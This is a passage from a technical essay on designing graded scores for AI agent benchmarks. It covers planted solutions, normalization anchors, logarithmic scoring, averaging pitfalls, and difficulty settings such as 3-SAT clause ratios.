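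Physicists use planted solutions to test optimization hardware. *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions* (2015) builds a large problem from small overlapping parts, each of which the planted answer minimizes. No other answer can do better on any part, so none can do better in total. According to *Temperature scaling law for quantum annealing optimizers* (2017), the main advantage of planting is that it avoids the need for exact solvers, which rapidly come to require too much computation as the number of variables grows. Perera, Akpabio and colleagues (2020) offer free software, *Chook*, that generates several kinds of planted problems with adjustable difficulty.

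Planted answers can be easy to guess. In one type of instance in *Temperature scaling law for quantum annealing optimizers*, every variable has the same value at the optimum. An evaluator who used this type would have to disguise the answer, for example by swapping the two possible values of randomly chosen variables.

That type of instance, called XORSAT, has a second weakness: an agent that can write code would need only a short program to solve it. Each rule in a XORSAT instance fixes whether the number of variables switched on in a small group is even or odd. These instances are very hard for programs that improve an answer by small changes, but *Generating Hard Ising Instances With Planted Solutions Using Post-Quantum Cryptographic Protocols* (2023) points out that Gaussian elimination, a standard method for simultaneous equations, solves them directly.

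Difficulty also depends on the number of rules. *The Quantum Adiabatic Algorithm applied to random optimization problems* (2012) describes a family of planted problems that are easy with few rules, hard with more, and easy again with very many. Some planting methods leave no statistical trace of the answer. *The Wishart planted ensemble* (2019) mentions one, "quiet planting", which produces graph-colouring problems with the same properties as random ones.

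### A known optimum or the best known answer

ALE-Bench and FrontierCS avoid problems with known optima. ALE-Bench reports that language models already rivalled advanced human contestants in programming contests with exact answers, so those tests were close to saturation. On problems without known optima, scores can keep rising after agents overtake the best humans. Human contestants in contests of this kind often beat the winning score by continuing to work on a problem after the contest ends. These contests also attract around 1,000 people each, which gives evaluators a large group to compare agents with.

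ALE-Bench records the problem's own score, such as the length of a delivery route, and the rank that score would have earned among the human entrants. It converts the rank into a "performance" number, usually between 0 and 3,500, that is comparable across problems. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 did best among models working without feedback, with an average performance of 1,044 against a human average of 1,260. The rank and performance number measure how an agent compares with people, but not how much better its answer could be. If two agents beat every human, both rank first, and only the problem's own score can separate them.

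Mang and colleagues argue that benchmarks of solved problems leave out much of real computer science, where finding the optimum is often impractical. They included a problem in FrontierCS, the predecessor of FrontierCS 2, only if a program could check and score every answer and generate new instances of varying difficulty. Answers no better than those from a trivial method usually score 0, and those that match a human expert's reference solution score 100.

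In one of the 156 problems, a program must fill a bag with 12 kinds of treasure without exceeding limits on mass and volume. A simple greedy method scores 0, an improved version of a contest winner's program scores 100, and GPT-5's program scored 74. Programs can't find the optimum mainly because they have to finish within one second. An evaluator with an exact solver and several hours might well find a solution and prove it optimal.

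Since the scale stops at 100, it can't show any improvement on the expert's solution until the maintainers replace the reference with a better one. When they do, an unchanged answer gets a lower score, so old and new results are comparable only if someone rescores the old answers. *HeuriGym* (2025), another benchmark that uses experts' best known results, also caps its quality score at the expert's level, although it allows an uncapped version.

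The choice of problems can also exaggerate the gap between models and human experts. On the FrontierCS contest problems, human experts scored 95.41 and the best model in 2025, Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored 29.37 on its first attempt. But reviewers had approved a problem only if the human solution was significantly stronger than the best model's, so part of the gap comes from how the problems were selected.

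A known optimum permanently fixes the top of the scale. No later answer can beat it, so a gap of 5% will mean the same in five years as it does today. However, requiring a known optimum narrows the choice of problems. HeuriGym argues that small, exactly solved instances have limited practical relevance, because people usually solve large problems with approximate methods. It also leaves out the travelling salesman problem and other famous problems, which models have probably seen many times in training.

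A proven bound is a useful compromise. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* tracks the best known tour of 1,904,711 places around the world. The current record, from October 2025, is 7,515,755,912 metres. Nobody has proved it optimal, but a lower bound from 2007 proves that the tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum. If an agent found a tour of 7,520,000,000 metres, the evaluator could say that it was between 0.06% and 0.10% above the optimum, which is precise enough for most comparisons.

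Loose bounds are less helpful. In the FrontierCS square-packing problem, the lower bound is the size of a container with no empty space. A packing scores 95 if it matches the reference packing and 100 if it closes at least about 91% of the gap between the reference and the bound. For ten unit squares, the reference container has sides of about 3.707, which mathematicians have proved to be the minimum. A score of 100 would need sides of about 3.21 or less, so an optimal packing of ten squares scores only 95.

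An evaluator who wants to measure how far an agent's solution falls short of the best possible one should use a problem with a known optimum or a tight bound. An open problem is better for testing whether agents can beat the best human result, as long as the score isn't capped at the human level.

### How a sound method can still give wrong verdicts

Solvers have bugs. Mehlhorn's lecture *Certifying Algorithms* gives the example of the commercial mathematics program Mathematica 4.2, which failed on a small optimization problem with whole-number variables. If no certificate is available, the evaluator can solve each instance with two independently written programs, as Xu and colleagues did for AlgoWorlds. Aarhus University's *Certifying Algorithms* notes that one of the two is often simple and slow, which limits the comparison to small inputs. The Waterloo team instead checked its searches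 by setting the cutoff one second above the best known tour, so that a correct search had to find a tour of that length again. An evaluator should also investigate any feasible answer that beats the stated optimum, because capping its score at 1 would hide the error.

Many instances have several optimal answers. If worker A charged 3 for job 1 instead of 4, giving A job 1, B job 2 and C job 3 would also cost 5. A verifier that compared the agent's assignment with a single stored answer would reject a correct one. Comparing objective values, here the total costs, avoids this. He et al. make a similar argument for pairing each question with a verifier instead of a reference answer. Alternatively, the evaluator can discard instances with more than one optimum, as Xu et al. did, but this makes the set less varied.

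Ambiguous wording can make the verifier and the agent solve different problems. In the grid problem, the lowest sum is 24 if the starting square counts and 22 if it doesn't. He and colleagues had a language model check sample questions for missing information, unclear goals and loopholes, then revised or discarded the problems that failed. A stricter check is to ask someone who has seen only the agent's instructions to write a second solver. If the two solvers disagree, either one has a bug or the instructions are unclear. Two solvers written from the same formal statement can't reveal ambiguous wording in the instructions, because both programmers already know what the evaluator meant.

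A generator may also produce instances with no solution, as happened with some river-crossing puzzles that researchers gave to language models. Every agent fails such an instance, and the failures look like a lack of ability. An instance with a planted solution always has at least one feasible answer. For other instances, the evaluator should store a feasible answer and run it through the verifier before testing any agents. A solver that gives up has not shown that an instance is impossible. Chen and colleagues likewise count an agent's unsuccessful search as a failure to find an answer, not as evidence that none exists. An evaluator who wants to include impossible instances needs certificates for those too. For example, showing that two of three workers can do only job 1 proves that no valid assignment exists.

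Finally, the verifier may not receive the answer that the agent gave. Some evaluators, including the designers of one maze test, use a language model to extract the answer from the agent's reply. That model can misread a correct answer or fix a wrong one, so the score can be wrong even if the verifier is perfect. Simple text-matching rules also make mistakes. The RESYN verifier for the grid problem looks for a whole number between two tags and would reject a correct "24" with a space before it. According to He and colleagues, an earlier study reported too low a score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because of problems extracting its answers.

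The safest solution is to make the agent submit its answer in a fixed format through a tool that reports formatting errors immediately. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should read a sample of the original replies, including some that passed, and compare them with the extracted answers.

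## Turning an answer into a score between 0 and 1

Before averaging results from instances with different optima, an evaluator has to put them on a common scale. Most graded benchmarks use some version of this procedure:

1. Check that the answer is feasible, and give it 0 if it isn't.
2. Compute the objective value from the answer itself, ignoring any value the agent reports.
3. Place that value between two *anchors*, reference results with fixed scores, such as 0 for a simple method and 1 for the optimum.
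4. Limit extreme values, for example by raising negative scores to 0.
5. Average the scores over all the instances.

### Infeasible answers

In the three-worker problem, an answer that leaves a job undone can cost less than the optimum. Giving such an answer 0 stops an agent from gaining by breaking the rules. The evaluator could instead add a penalty for each broken rule, but would then have to decide how large the penalty for an undone job should be. If it is too small, an agent can still gain by leaving the job undone.

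*CO-Bench* (2025), in which agents write programs for 36 optimization problems, gives 0 to infeasible answers and to programs that crash. *SpecEvo* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, specifies that this 0 is the final score and is never entered into the formula as an objective value. Otherwise, when lower values are better, a crash would beat every real answer.

The main argument against the rule is that it treats very different failures alike. An agent that places 29 of 30 workers correctly and gives the last one a job that is already taken scores the same as an agent that submits nothing. The average score also mixes two abilities, because it equals the share of feasible answers multiplied by the average score of those answers. In the AlgoWorlds results of Xu and colleagues, GLM 5.2 averaged 0.35 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.28. GLM's answers were feasible 65% of the time, and the feasible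 ones averaged 0.55, compared with 84% and 0.34 for DeepSeek. A user might prefer GLM if they can check a plan and ask for another, and DeepSeek otherwise.

Models can often find feasible answers without finding optimal ones. In *ConstraintBench* (2026), six models produced feasible answers to 85% of the problems about where to build facilities, but none of those answers counted as optimal, and their median gap was 9.41%. On production planning, the median gap of the feasible answers was only 0.03%.

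Reporting only the quality of feasible answers would be misleading too. *MazeEval* (2025) measures how direct an agent's route is, but only in mazes the agent solved. As the mazes grow, an agent solves fewer of them, and mostly the easier ones, so its average can stay high while its ability falls sharply. *FrontierOR* avoids this by reporting three shares of all cases: those with a feasible answer, those with a feasible answer no more than 1% worse than the reference, and those that also matched the reference solver's speed.

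The zero is a sensible default, as long as the evaluator publishes the feasibility rate next to the average score.

### Ratios and gaps

When a problem asks for the lowest cost, the simplest score is the optimal cost divided by the answer's cost. The greedy shortcut costs 6 and the optimum is 5, so the shortcut scores 5/6, or about 0.83.

Suppose worker A charges 10 more for every job. Every assignment becomes 10 more expensive, so the choice between them is the same as before. But the shortcut's score rises to 15/16, or 0.94, and the worst assignment's score rises from 0.45 to 0.71. Real problems often include fixed costs like this, such as wages that a delivery company pays whichever route its drivers take. A large enough fixed cost would bring any agent's score close to 1.

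Ausiello and Paschos (2005) explain in *Differential approximation*, their survey of alternative measures, that no formula using only the answer's cost and the optimum can avoid this. Subtracting the optimum from every cost, then dividing by the gap between the answer's cost and the optimum, turns any suboptimal answer into one with cost 1, where the optimum is 0. A formula unaffected by these changes would therefore have to give every suboptimal answer the same score, as pass/fail scoring does.

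The solution is to add a third number, the lower anchor. The *normalized gap* is

(anchor − cost) / (anchor − optimum)

With the worst assignment as the anchor, a fixed cost cancels out. The shortcut scores (11 − 6)/(11 − 5) = 0.83 before A raises its prices and (21 − 16)/(21 − 15) = 0.83 afterwards.

Ausiello and Paschos give a case where the simple ratio depends on what the evaluator counts, even without an added cost. Suppose a building has 100 junctions, and every corridor needs a guard at one end or the other. The best plan uses 90 guards and an agent's plan uses 95, so the ratio is 90/95, or about 0.95. If the evaluator instead counts unguarded junctions, the agent's plan leaves 5 and the best plan leaves 10, so the ratio is 0.5. The normalized gap is 0.5 either way, taking a guard at every junction as the worst plan. *Measuring the Quality of Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming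 Problems* had already criticized the customary percentage error and set out the properties a proper measure should have.

### Where to put the lower anchor

The normalized gap depends heavily on the anchor. The table compares the simple ratio with three versions of the gap, raising negative scores to 0. The last row gives the average score of an agent that picks one of the six assignments at random.

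| Total cost | Optimum / cost | Gap from the worst (11) | Gap from the random average (7.33) | Gap from the greedy answer (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The worst answer is a natural zero point because it depends only on the problem. But the resulting scale is generous, since random choice scores 0.61. The worst answer can also be hard to find. Ausiello and Paschos note that for the travelling salesman problem, finding the longest tour is as hard as finding the shortest.

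If random feasible answers are easy to generate, a few thousand of them are enough to estimate the random average. Scoring that average as 0 makes 0 the expected score of random choice, unless the evaluator raises negative scores to 0. Without that floor, the worst assignment scores −1.57, and random choice averages exactly 0 because its bad answers cancel its good ones. With the floor, random choice averages 0.38. An evaluator who uses a floor should therefore run a random agent through the whole scoring procedure and publish the result.

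Setting the score of 0 at the greedy answer works well for agents that nearly always beat it, because their scores then spread over the whole scale. For weaker agents it is little better than pass/fail scoring, and in this small example the two are identical. If the greedy method finds the optimum, the formula divides by zero. If the greedy answer is only slightly worse than the optimum, a tiny difference in the quality of an agent's answer can move the score from 1 to 0. An evaluator can avoid both problems by discarding instances where the gap between the greedy answer and the optimum is below a fixed minimum.

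### Answers made of many parts

Some tasks have answers made up of items or steps, so an answer can be partly right even when there is no quantity to minimize. If an agent has to sort the numbers from 1 to 10, an evaluator could count the numbers in the right place, the numbers before the first error, or the numbers in the longest correctly ordered subsequence, which is the largest set of numbers that appear in the right order if you skip the others.

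| Answer | In the right place | Before the first error | Longest ordered subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 2 3 4 5 10 9 8 7 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 3 2 5 4 7 6 9 8 10 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The first answer is one move away from correct, but two of the measures score it 0. The longest ordered subsequence suits sorting because 10 minus its length is the number of items someone would have to move to fix the list. Counting items in the right place is better when each item is independent of the others, as in a table the agent has to fill in.

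Counting steps before the first error makes sense when an error ruins everything after it, as in a sequence of moves in a puzzle. This count shows improvement earlier than a pass rate does. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, an agent completes an average of 2.3 steps before its first error at 70% accuracy per step and 4.0 at 80%, although its pass rate barely changes. But the count leaves out everything after an early error, even if the agent notices the error and recovers.

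For tasks where an agent moves towards a goal, an evaluator can score the share of the distance covered, which is 1 minus the remaining distance divided by the distance at the start. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), which tests agents in mazes with locked doors, explains that the distance has to count the actions still needed. Suppose the goal is 10 squares from the start, but fetching the key and opening the door brings the shortest solution to 40 actions. An agent that walks straight to the locked door might end up one square from the goal but 45 actions away from reaching it. It has covered 90% of the distance in squares, but its progress in actions is slightly negative. Counting actions also gives an agent credit for going the other way to pick up the key, without the evaluator having to list the key as a subgoal.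 The evaluator can find the exact number of actions left by searching through every combination of position, direction, items held and doors opened.

The evaluator must also decide when to measure. The maze test uses the agent's final position, whereas *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores video games by the furthest progress an agent made at any time. That is reasonable for a game that always ends in a crash, but in a maze it would reward an agent for passing near the goal by accident.

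Comparing an agent's path with a stored solution is riskier. *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026) measures progress through a maze by how much of the reference path appears, in order, in the agent's route. A route that enters every dead end still contains the whole reference path, so it gets full marks. In a maze with several equally short routes, a perfect solution could score poorly because it differs from the stored one. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs no stored path. It scores routes that miss the goal by how close they end to it, and gives lower scores to routes that reach the goal but are longer than necessary.

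### What a random answer earns

Partial scores can look like evidence of skill when they are partly luck. A random ordering of 10 numbers has one number in the right place on average and about 0.1 before the first error, but its longest ordered subsequence contains more than 4. For *n* items, the average length is roughly

2√*n* + 0.5 − 1.77 *n*^(1/6)

according to *A Stirling-type formula for the distribution of the length of longest increasing subsequences* (2022). For 100 items this comes to 20 + 0.5 − 3.8, or about 16.7. An agent that shuffled 100 items blindly would score about 17%.

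The share falls as the list grows, to about 8% for 500 items and 6% for 1,000. An agent that guesses will therefore appear to get worse on longer lists, and an evaluator could mistake this for the effect of difficulty.

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that each hold part of the data, and uses this measure for its hardest tasks. With 50 or more agents, no run succeeded, but partial scores were between 8% and 16%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents gathered some of the information but failed to combine it. That may be true, but they give no score for random answers, and a random ordering would earn a similar score on a sorting task with a few hundred items.

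The correction is to subtract the random score and stretch what remains back to a full scale:

(score − random score) / (1 − random score)

An agent with a raw score of 0.30 on 100 items would get (0.30 − 0.167)/(1 − 0.167), or 0.16. This is the normalized gap again, with the random average as the lower anchor. An evaluator who publishes raw scores instead should report the random score next to them.

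The top of the scale is worth testing too. In *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026), random actions scored 0 throughout, but a program that follows the shortest path scored as low as 0.94 in some columns. An agent that scored 0.94 there would have matched the program despite scoring below 1.

### A logarithmic score

Some quantities vary so much that a linear scale is hard to use. The original query in query-optimize takes about 300 seconds. Suppose a reference solution takes 30 seconds, and the evaluator scores the original query 0 and the reference 1. A linear score for other solutions then depends on whether the evaluator measures seconds or speedup.

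| Runtime | Speedup | Linear in seconds | Linear in speedup | Logarithmic, clipped at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 s | 1× | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 s | 2× | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 30 s | 10× | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 s | 100× | 1.10 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.3 s | 1,000× | 1.11 | 111 | 3 |
| 0.03 s | 10,000× | 1.11 | 1,111 | 3 |

A score based on seconds gives almost no extra credit for beating the reference, while in a score based on speedup, one extreme result can outweigh a hundred ordinary ones. The logarithmic score is the same whether the evaluator measures seconds or speedup.

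Dong and colleagues derive this score from two requirements. First, it should not depend on the unit, so that seconds and milliseconds give the same result. If *J* is the measured quantity and *J*_base its value for a simple baseline, the score must then be a function *f* of the ratio *x* = *J*/*J*_base. Second, credit should add up when improvements combine. If one change doubles the speed and another triples it, the two together make the query six times as fast, and the score for that should be the sum of the scores for the two changes. In general,

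*f*(*xy*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*)

This determines the function almost completely. Setting *x* and *y* to 1 gives *f*(1) = 0, so the baseline scores 0. Setting both to 2 gives *f*(4) = 2*f*(2), and repeating the step gives *f*(2^*t*) = *t* *f*(2) for every whole number *t*. The same reasoning covers fractions, since two improvements by a factor of √2 must earn as much as one doubling. If small changes in the quantity never make the score jump, the rule holds for every *t*, and *f* must be a constant times the logarithm of *x*. The constant follows from giving the reference, *J*_ref, a score of 1:

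score = log(*J*/*J*_base) / log(*J*_ref/*J*_base)

Dong and colleagues then limit the score to between 0 and 3. Any result worse than the baseline scores 0, as does any run that fails the validity check. To reach 3, an agent must improve on the baseline by the cube of the factor by which the reference improves on it, or 1,000 times in the example.

Clipping scores at 3 prevents a single task from deciding the average, because each of *n* tasks can add at most 3/*n*. Without the clip, a task can distort the average most when the reference barely beats the baseline. One task in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for speeding up software, has an expert solution only 1.001 times as fast as the original code. An agent that doubled the original speed would score log 2/log 1.001, or about 693, without a clip. Dong and colleagues describe the limit of 3 as a convention and advise evaluators to exclude such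 tasks even when scores are clipped. If many runs reach the limit, they recommend a stronger reference.

If a problem has a known optimum, the evaluator can use it as the reference. No answer can then score above 1, so clipping is unnecessary.

The logarithm isn't always the right choice, however. It treats a fall from 200 to 100 as equal to a fall from 20 to 10. That makes sense for runtimes, where people care about ratios, but less so for a budget, where the first fall saves ten times as much money. Adding the same fixed cost to every answer also changes a logarithmic score. With the worst assignment as the baseline, the greedy shortcut scores 0.77 on the original prices and 0.81 after A adds 10 to each of its prices. Dong and colleagues recommend a linear score for quantities with no natural zero. If the optimum is zero, as with the number of late deliveries on a good schedule, neither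 the logarithm nor the simple ratio works. CO-Bench uses a shifted ratio for such instances, while the normalized gap needs no special treatment.

### A scale with the baseline at 0.1

If the baseline is the lowest possible score, all results worse than the baseline get the same score. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to keep the differences among those results in *AI4AI-Bench*. Their benchmark gives an agent four hours to improve the algorithm that a research project uses to produce a model. The evaluators then run the new code and test the resulting model. The ten tasks have very different measures, including the share of problems solved and the quality of generated images.

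Each task has three anchors. A model that knows nothing about the task scores 0, the project's original algorithm scores 0.1 and the best value that the measure allows scores 1. The score rises linearly between neighbouring anchors. The bottom anchor accounts for guessing, so 50% accuracy scores 0 on a test of choosing the better of two replies.

Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, including 19 that returned no usable model. If the baseline had been the lowest point on the scale, all 124 would have scored 0.

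Because the baseline is so low, an agent loses little if a change fails. An agent that leaves the algorithm alone scores 0.1. A risky change with an even chance of ruining the model or closing a fifth of the distance to the optimum scores either 0 or 0.28, for an average of 0.14. The scale therefore rewards risk-taking, which suits a benchmark for research ideas but would be a bad incentive for an agent that edits working software.

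Chi and colleagues also had to choose units before drawing the straight lines. One task measures perplexity, which shows how badly a language model predicts text and equals 1 for a perfect predictor. A submission reduced it from 53.4 to 16.2. On the raw scale, this closes (53.4 − 16.2)/(53.4 − 1), or 71%, of the distance to the optimum. But perplexity grows exponentially with the error that these models are trained to reduce, so the score uses its logarithm. That fell from 3.98 to 2.79, which closes only 30% of the distance. The submission therefore scored 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30, or 0.37.

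The top anchor in AI4AI-Bench can be unreachable, unlike the proven optimum of an assignment problem. Some assignment achieves the optimum of 5, but no language model can predict ordinary text perfectly, so nobody will ever score 1 on the perplexity task. The best system's average of 0.25 therefore shows how far it was from the limits of the measures, not from the best possible algorithm.

### How averaging can undo the benefit

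Combining graded scores into one number can hide large differences between agents. Suppose one agent scores 1 on four tasks and 0.01 on a fifth, and another scores 0.5 on the same four and 0.01 on the fifth. Their ordinary averages are 0.80 and 0.40, but their harmonic means (the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score) are 0.048 and 0.046, because the 0.01 score accounts for most of that sum for both agents. SWE-fficiency's official score is a harmonic mean, and Dong and colleagues found that it separated the leading models less well than a pass/fail score did.

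Adding up the costs before dividing causes the opposite problem, because large instances dominate. An agent might pick the worst assignment for three workers, at a cost of 11, and an assignment for a large company that costs 5,050 when the optimum is 5,000. Its total cost would be only about 1% above the total optimum. Scoring each instance separately and then averaging shows the poor result on the small instance. The evaluator can also average within each kind of problem first, as CO-Bench does, so that kinds with more instances don't count for more.

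Even an ordinary average can depend on very few tasks if scores have no upper limit. When Dong and colleagues applied a linear score to ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks contributed 79% of the total, compared with 11% under the logarithmic score.

A scale that stops at 1 reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In one AI4AI-Bench task, agents train a model to solve puzzles on a board, and several agents got it to solve every one. They scored 1 there, while scores on most other tasks stayed below 0.3. The best configuration in the study, Claude Opus 5 at medium reasoning effort, averaged 0.288, ahead of the same model at maximum effort with 0.225. Without the puzzle task, the averages are 0.209 and 0.231, so the order reverses. An evaluator can detect this by leaving out each task in turn and checking whether the ranking changes.

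## Setting the difficulty and checking that it works

A generator is a program that takes a difficulty setting and a random seed (a number that determines its random choices) and produces an instance. For the assignment problem, the difficulty setting could be the number of workers, and the generator would fill a table with random prices. A different seed gives a different table of the same size, so an evaluator can make as many new instances as they need at each level, and no agent will have seen them in training.

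*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) describes 400 problem generators for training language models, each with a difficulty level set by a whole number *d*. One generator builds a random function from *d* + 2 components, differentiates it, and asks the model to integrate the result. Another asks for a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. It puts *d* + 3 points in a random order, links each point to the next, then adds random extra links. Both generators build the problem from a known answer, so they don't have to solve it themselves.

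Most difficulty parameters control the size of an instance, the number of steps it takes or its structure. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of over 100 generators, has all three kinds. If the task is to rotate a grid of numbers, the evaluator can enlarge the grid. If it is to apply a series of changes to a grid, the evaluator can ask for more changes. If it is to find the shortest path through a grid with blocked squares, the evaluator can block more squares, which changes the difficulty without enlarging the grid.

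### Why size is not enough

The best-studied example of the effect of structure is 3-SAT, a logic problem. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a restaurant order. Each guest names three dishes they like or dislike. A guest is satisfied if the order includes at least one dish they like or leaves out at least one they dislike. The task is to find an order that satisfies everyone, or report that none exists. In standard terms, the dishes are variables and the guests are clauses.

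With *n* dishes there are 2^*n* possible orders. A guest rejects an order only if all three of their preferences fail, which happens for one order in eight. With *m* guests, the average number of acceptable orders is therefore

2^*n* × (7/8)^*m*

With 75 dishes and 75 guests, the average number of solutions is about 1.7 quintillion, so a solver quickly finds one. With 450 guests, the average is about 0.0003, so nearly every instance has no solution, and a solver runs into contradictions soon after it fixes a few dishes. With 320 guests, or about 4.27 per dish, the average is about 10,000, but a few instances with very many solutions account for most of that, and only roughly half the instances have any solution. A solver often has to search for a long time to find out whether one of these instances has a solution.

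Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, measured how difficulty varies with the ratio of clauses to variables by running MiniSat, a standard solver, on random formulas with 75 variables. The median number of decisions MiniSat made peaked near 4.26 clauses per variable and was much lower on both sides. If an evaluator fixes the number of variables and keeps adding clauses, the instances will therefore get harder at first and then easier.

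Answers are also harder to guess near the peak, because nearly all instances with few clauses are satisfiable and nearly all with many clauses are not. For this reason, *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) recommends drawing instances from the region where about half are satisfiable.

### Whether language models find the same instances hard

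Hazra and colleagues tested five language models on about 5,000 formulas with up to 10 variables. Most of the models did well on formulas with few or many clauses, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the solver's peak. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones.

Zhang and colleagues found no such dip with 75 variables. They gave 12 models 320 formulas at each of five ratios, from 3.5 to 5.5 clauses per variable. Most of the models answered "satisfiable" almost every time, so their accuracy fell from nearly 100% at a ratio of 3.5, where that answer is right, to nearly 0% at 5 and above, where it is wrong. Only GPT-5 came at all close to matching the solver's results. It gave fewer "satisfiable" answers as the ratio rose, though the change came later and more gradually than in the solver's results.

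The difference in size probably explains the conflict. With 10 variables, the number of clauses matters a great deal, because a random assignment satisfies 10 clauses 26% of the time but 43 clauses only 0.3% of the time. With 75 variables, most of the models apparently couldn't search at all, and their scores depended on their default answer. Guessing may have affected the smaller test too. Hazra and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate long inputs with unsatisfiable formulas, which would raise their accuracy on formulas with many clauses without any reasoning.

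To remove the benefit of guessing, Zhang and colleagues took unsatisfiable formulas and made each one satisfiable with one small edit, such as reversing a single preference. A model got credit only if it judged both versions correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gets half the formulas right but none of the pairs, and tossing a coin gets a quarter of the pairs. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables and 35% with 50, although only about a fifth of its 50-variable runs finished before the time limit. When each clause had two preferences instead of three, GPT-5 still did well with 50 variables. A fast exact algorithm exists for that version, so the structure of the problem affected how hard it was for the model as well as for solvers.

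### How existing benchmarks define their levels

An evaluator can also prevent guessing by using only satisfiable formulas and asking for the solution itself. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this for 25 NP-hard problems with easily checked solutions in *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (NPPC). They designed NPPC so that evaluators can always add larger instances when models master the existing ones.

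The ten NPPC levels for 3-SAT run from 5 variables and 5 clauses to 80 of each. One clause per variable is far below the ratio that is hardest for solvers. A random formula with 80 variables and 80 clauses has about 28 quintillion solutions on average, and a solver finds one almost immediately. The models had to work without tools, and most fell from at least 80% accuracy on the easiest level to nearly 0% on the hardest. DeepSeek-R1 fell to 15% or less. The models probably struggled because they had to keep track of 80 clauses without making a mistake.

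Yang and colleagues argue that a problem's difficulty for a solver is a poor guide to its difficulty for a language model, because solvers and language models fail for different reasons. They set the levels by hand, then adjusted them using the results of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, aiming for over 90% success at level 1 and under 10% at level 10. This keeps the levels in a useful range, but both models were among the ten tested, so the fall in their scores at higher levels partly reflects how the researchers set the difficulty.

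They also argue that tools can't defeat NPPC, because no known tool solves every large instance quickly. That is true of the problems in general, but not of the current 3-SAT levels. Hazra and colleagues note that solvers can handle thousands of variables. A test for agents that can run code would need much larger formulas, with a clause-to-variable ratio near 4.27.

Reasoning Gym has an easy and a hard setting for each task. From easy to hard, the accuracy of o3-mini fell by 71.9 percentage points on tasks about computer code, 33.8 on graph problems and 25.6 on algorithms. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by a similar 61.8, 29.6 and 27.9 points. The settings strongly affected the scores, but both models date from early 2025, so these results are poor evidence about current agents.

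Stojanovski and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the models' skills are shallow. Compounding errors could also cause them. In the grid-rotation task, grids go up to 10 × 10 on the easy setting and 50 × 50 on the hard one. A model that places each number correctly 99.9% of the time would get a 10 × 10 grid entirely right in 90% of cases and a 50 × 50 grid in 8%, even though it used the same method for both.

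RLVE adjusts the difficulty while a model is training. The model starts at level 0 of each kind of problem. When the model solves at least 90% of the problems at its highest level, RLVE adds the next level, and drops the lowest once there are more than four. Zeng and colleagues designed the levels so that any easier problem is part of a harder one. For example, a model that can sort any list of 11 numbers can also sort any list of 10, because adding one very small number turns the shorter task into the longer one.

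This rule is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that a typical random instance gets harder. Adding guests to a restaurant order keeps all the earlier guests' demands, but past the peak in difficulty, it makes most instances easier for a solver. Levels also aren't comparable between problems. Level 10 means about 8 numbers in the sorting task and 13 points in the route task. After 400 training steps on 256 kinds of problem, the highest levels models had reached ranged from 0 to 12.

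Training with RLVE raised a small model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing its original training raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing power. The two methods differed in both their problems and how they set difficulty, but adaptive difficulty also beat a fixed range of 0 to 20 on the same problems. With a fixed range of 0 to 1, the model soon solved everything and stopped learning, and with a range of 0 to 100, most problems were too hard to learn from. Evaluators have a similar reason to avoid instances that every agent solves or every agent fails, since these can't distinguish between agents.

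### Fitting a success curve

Suppose an agent that can't run code solves 20 assignment problems at each of five sizes, and passes only if it finds the optimum.

| Number of workers | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes out of 20 | 20 | 18 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Pass rate on the fitted curve | 99% | 92% | 65% | 24% | 5% |

The last row comes from fitting a common S-shaped curve,

pass rate = 1 / (1 + (*x*/*h*)^*k*)

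where *x* is the number of workers, *h* is the size at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *k* is the steepness of the fall. The best fit has *h* = 26 and *k* = 2.6. The evaluator can report the half-success point of 26 workers as the agent's graded result. With only 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 20 to 32 workers.

The overall pass rate is 57%, but it depends on the mix of instance sizes. If the evaluator added 100 more instances with five workers and the agent passed them all, the pass rate would rise to 78%, while the half-success point would hardly change. Adding instances with around 20 to 40 workers, where the result is least predictable, would make the estimate of the half-success point more precise.

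When difficulty is the number of steps, the earlier formula for compounding errors gives the half-success length directly, as ln(0.5)/ln(*p*).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Each time the error rate falls to a tenth, the agent can handle tasks about ten times as long.

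### Human time as the scale

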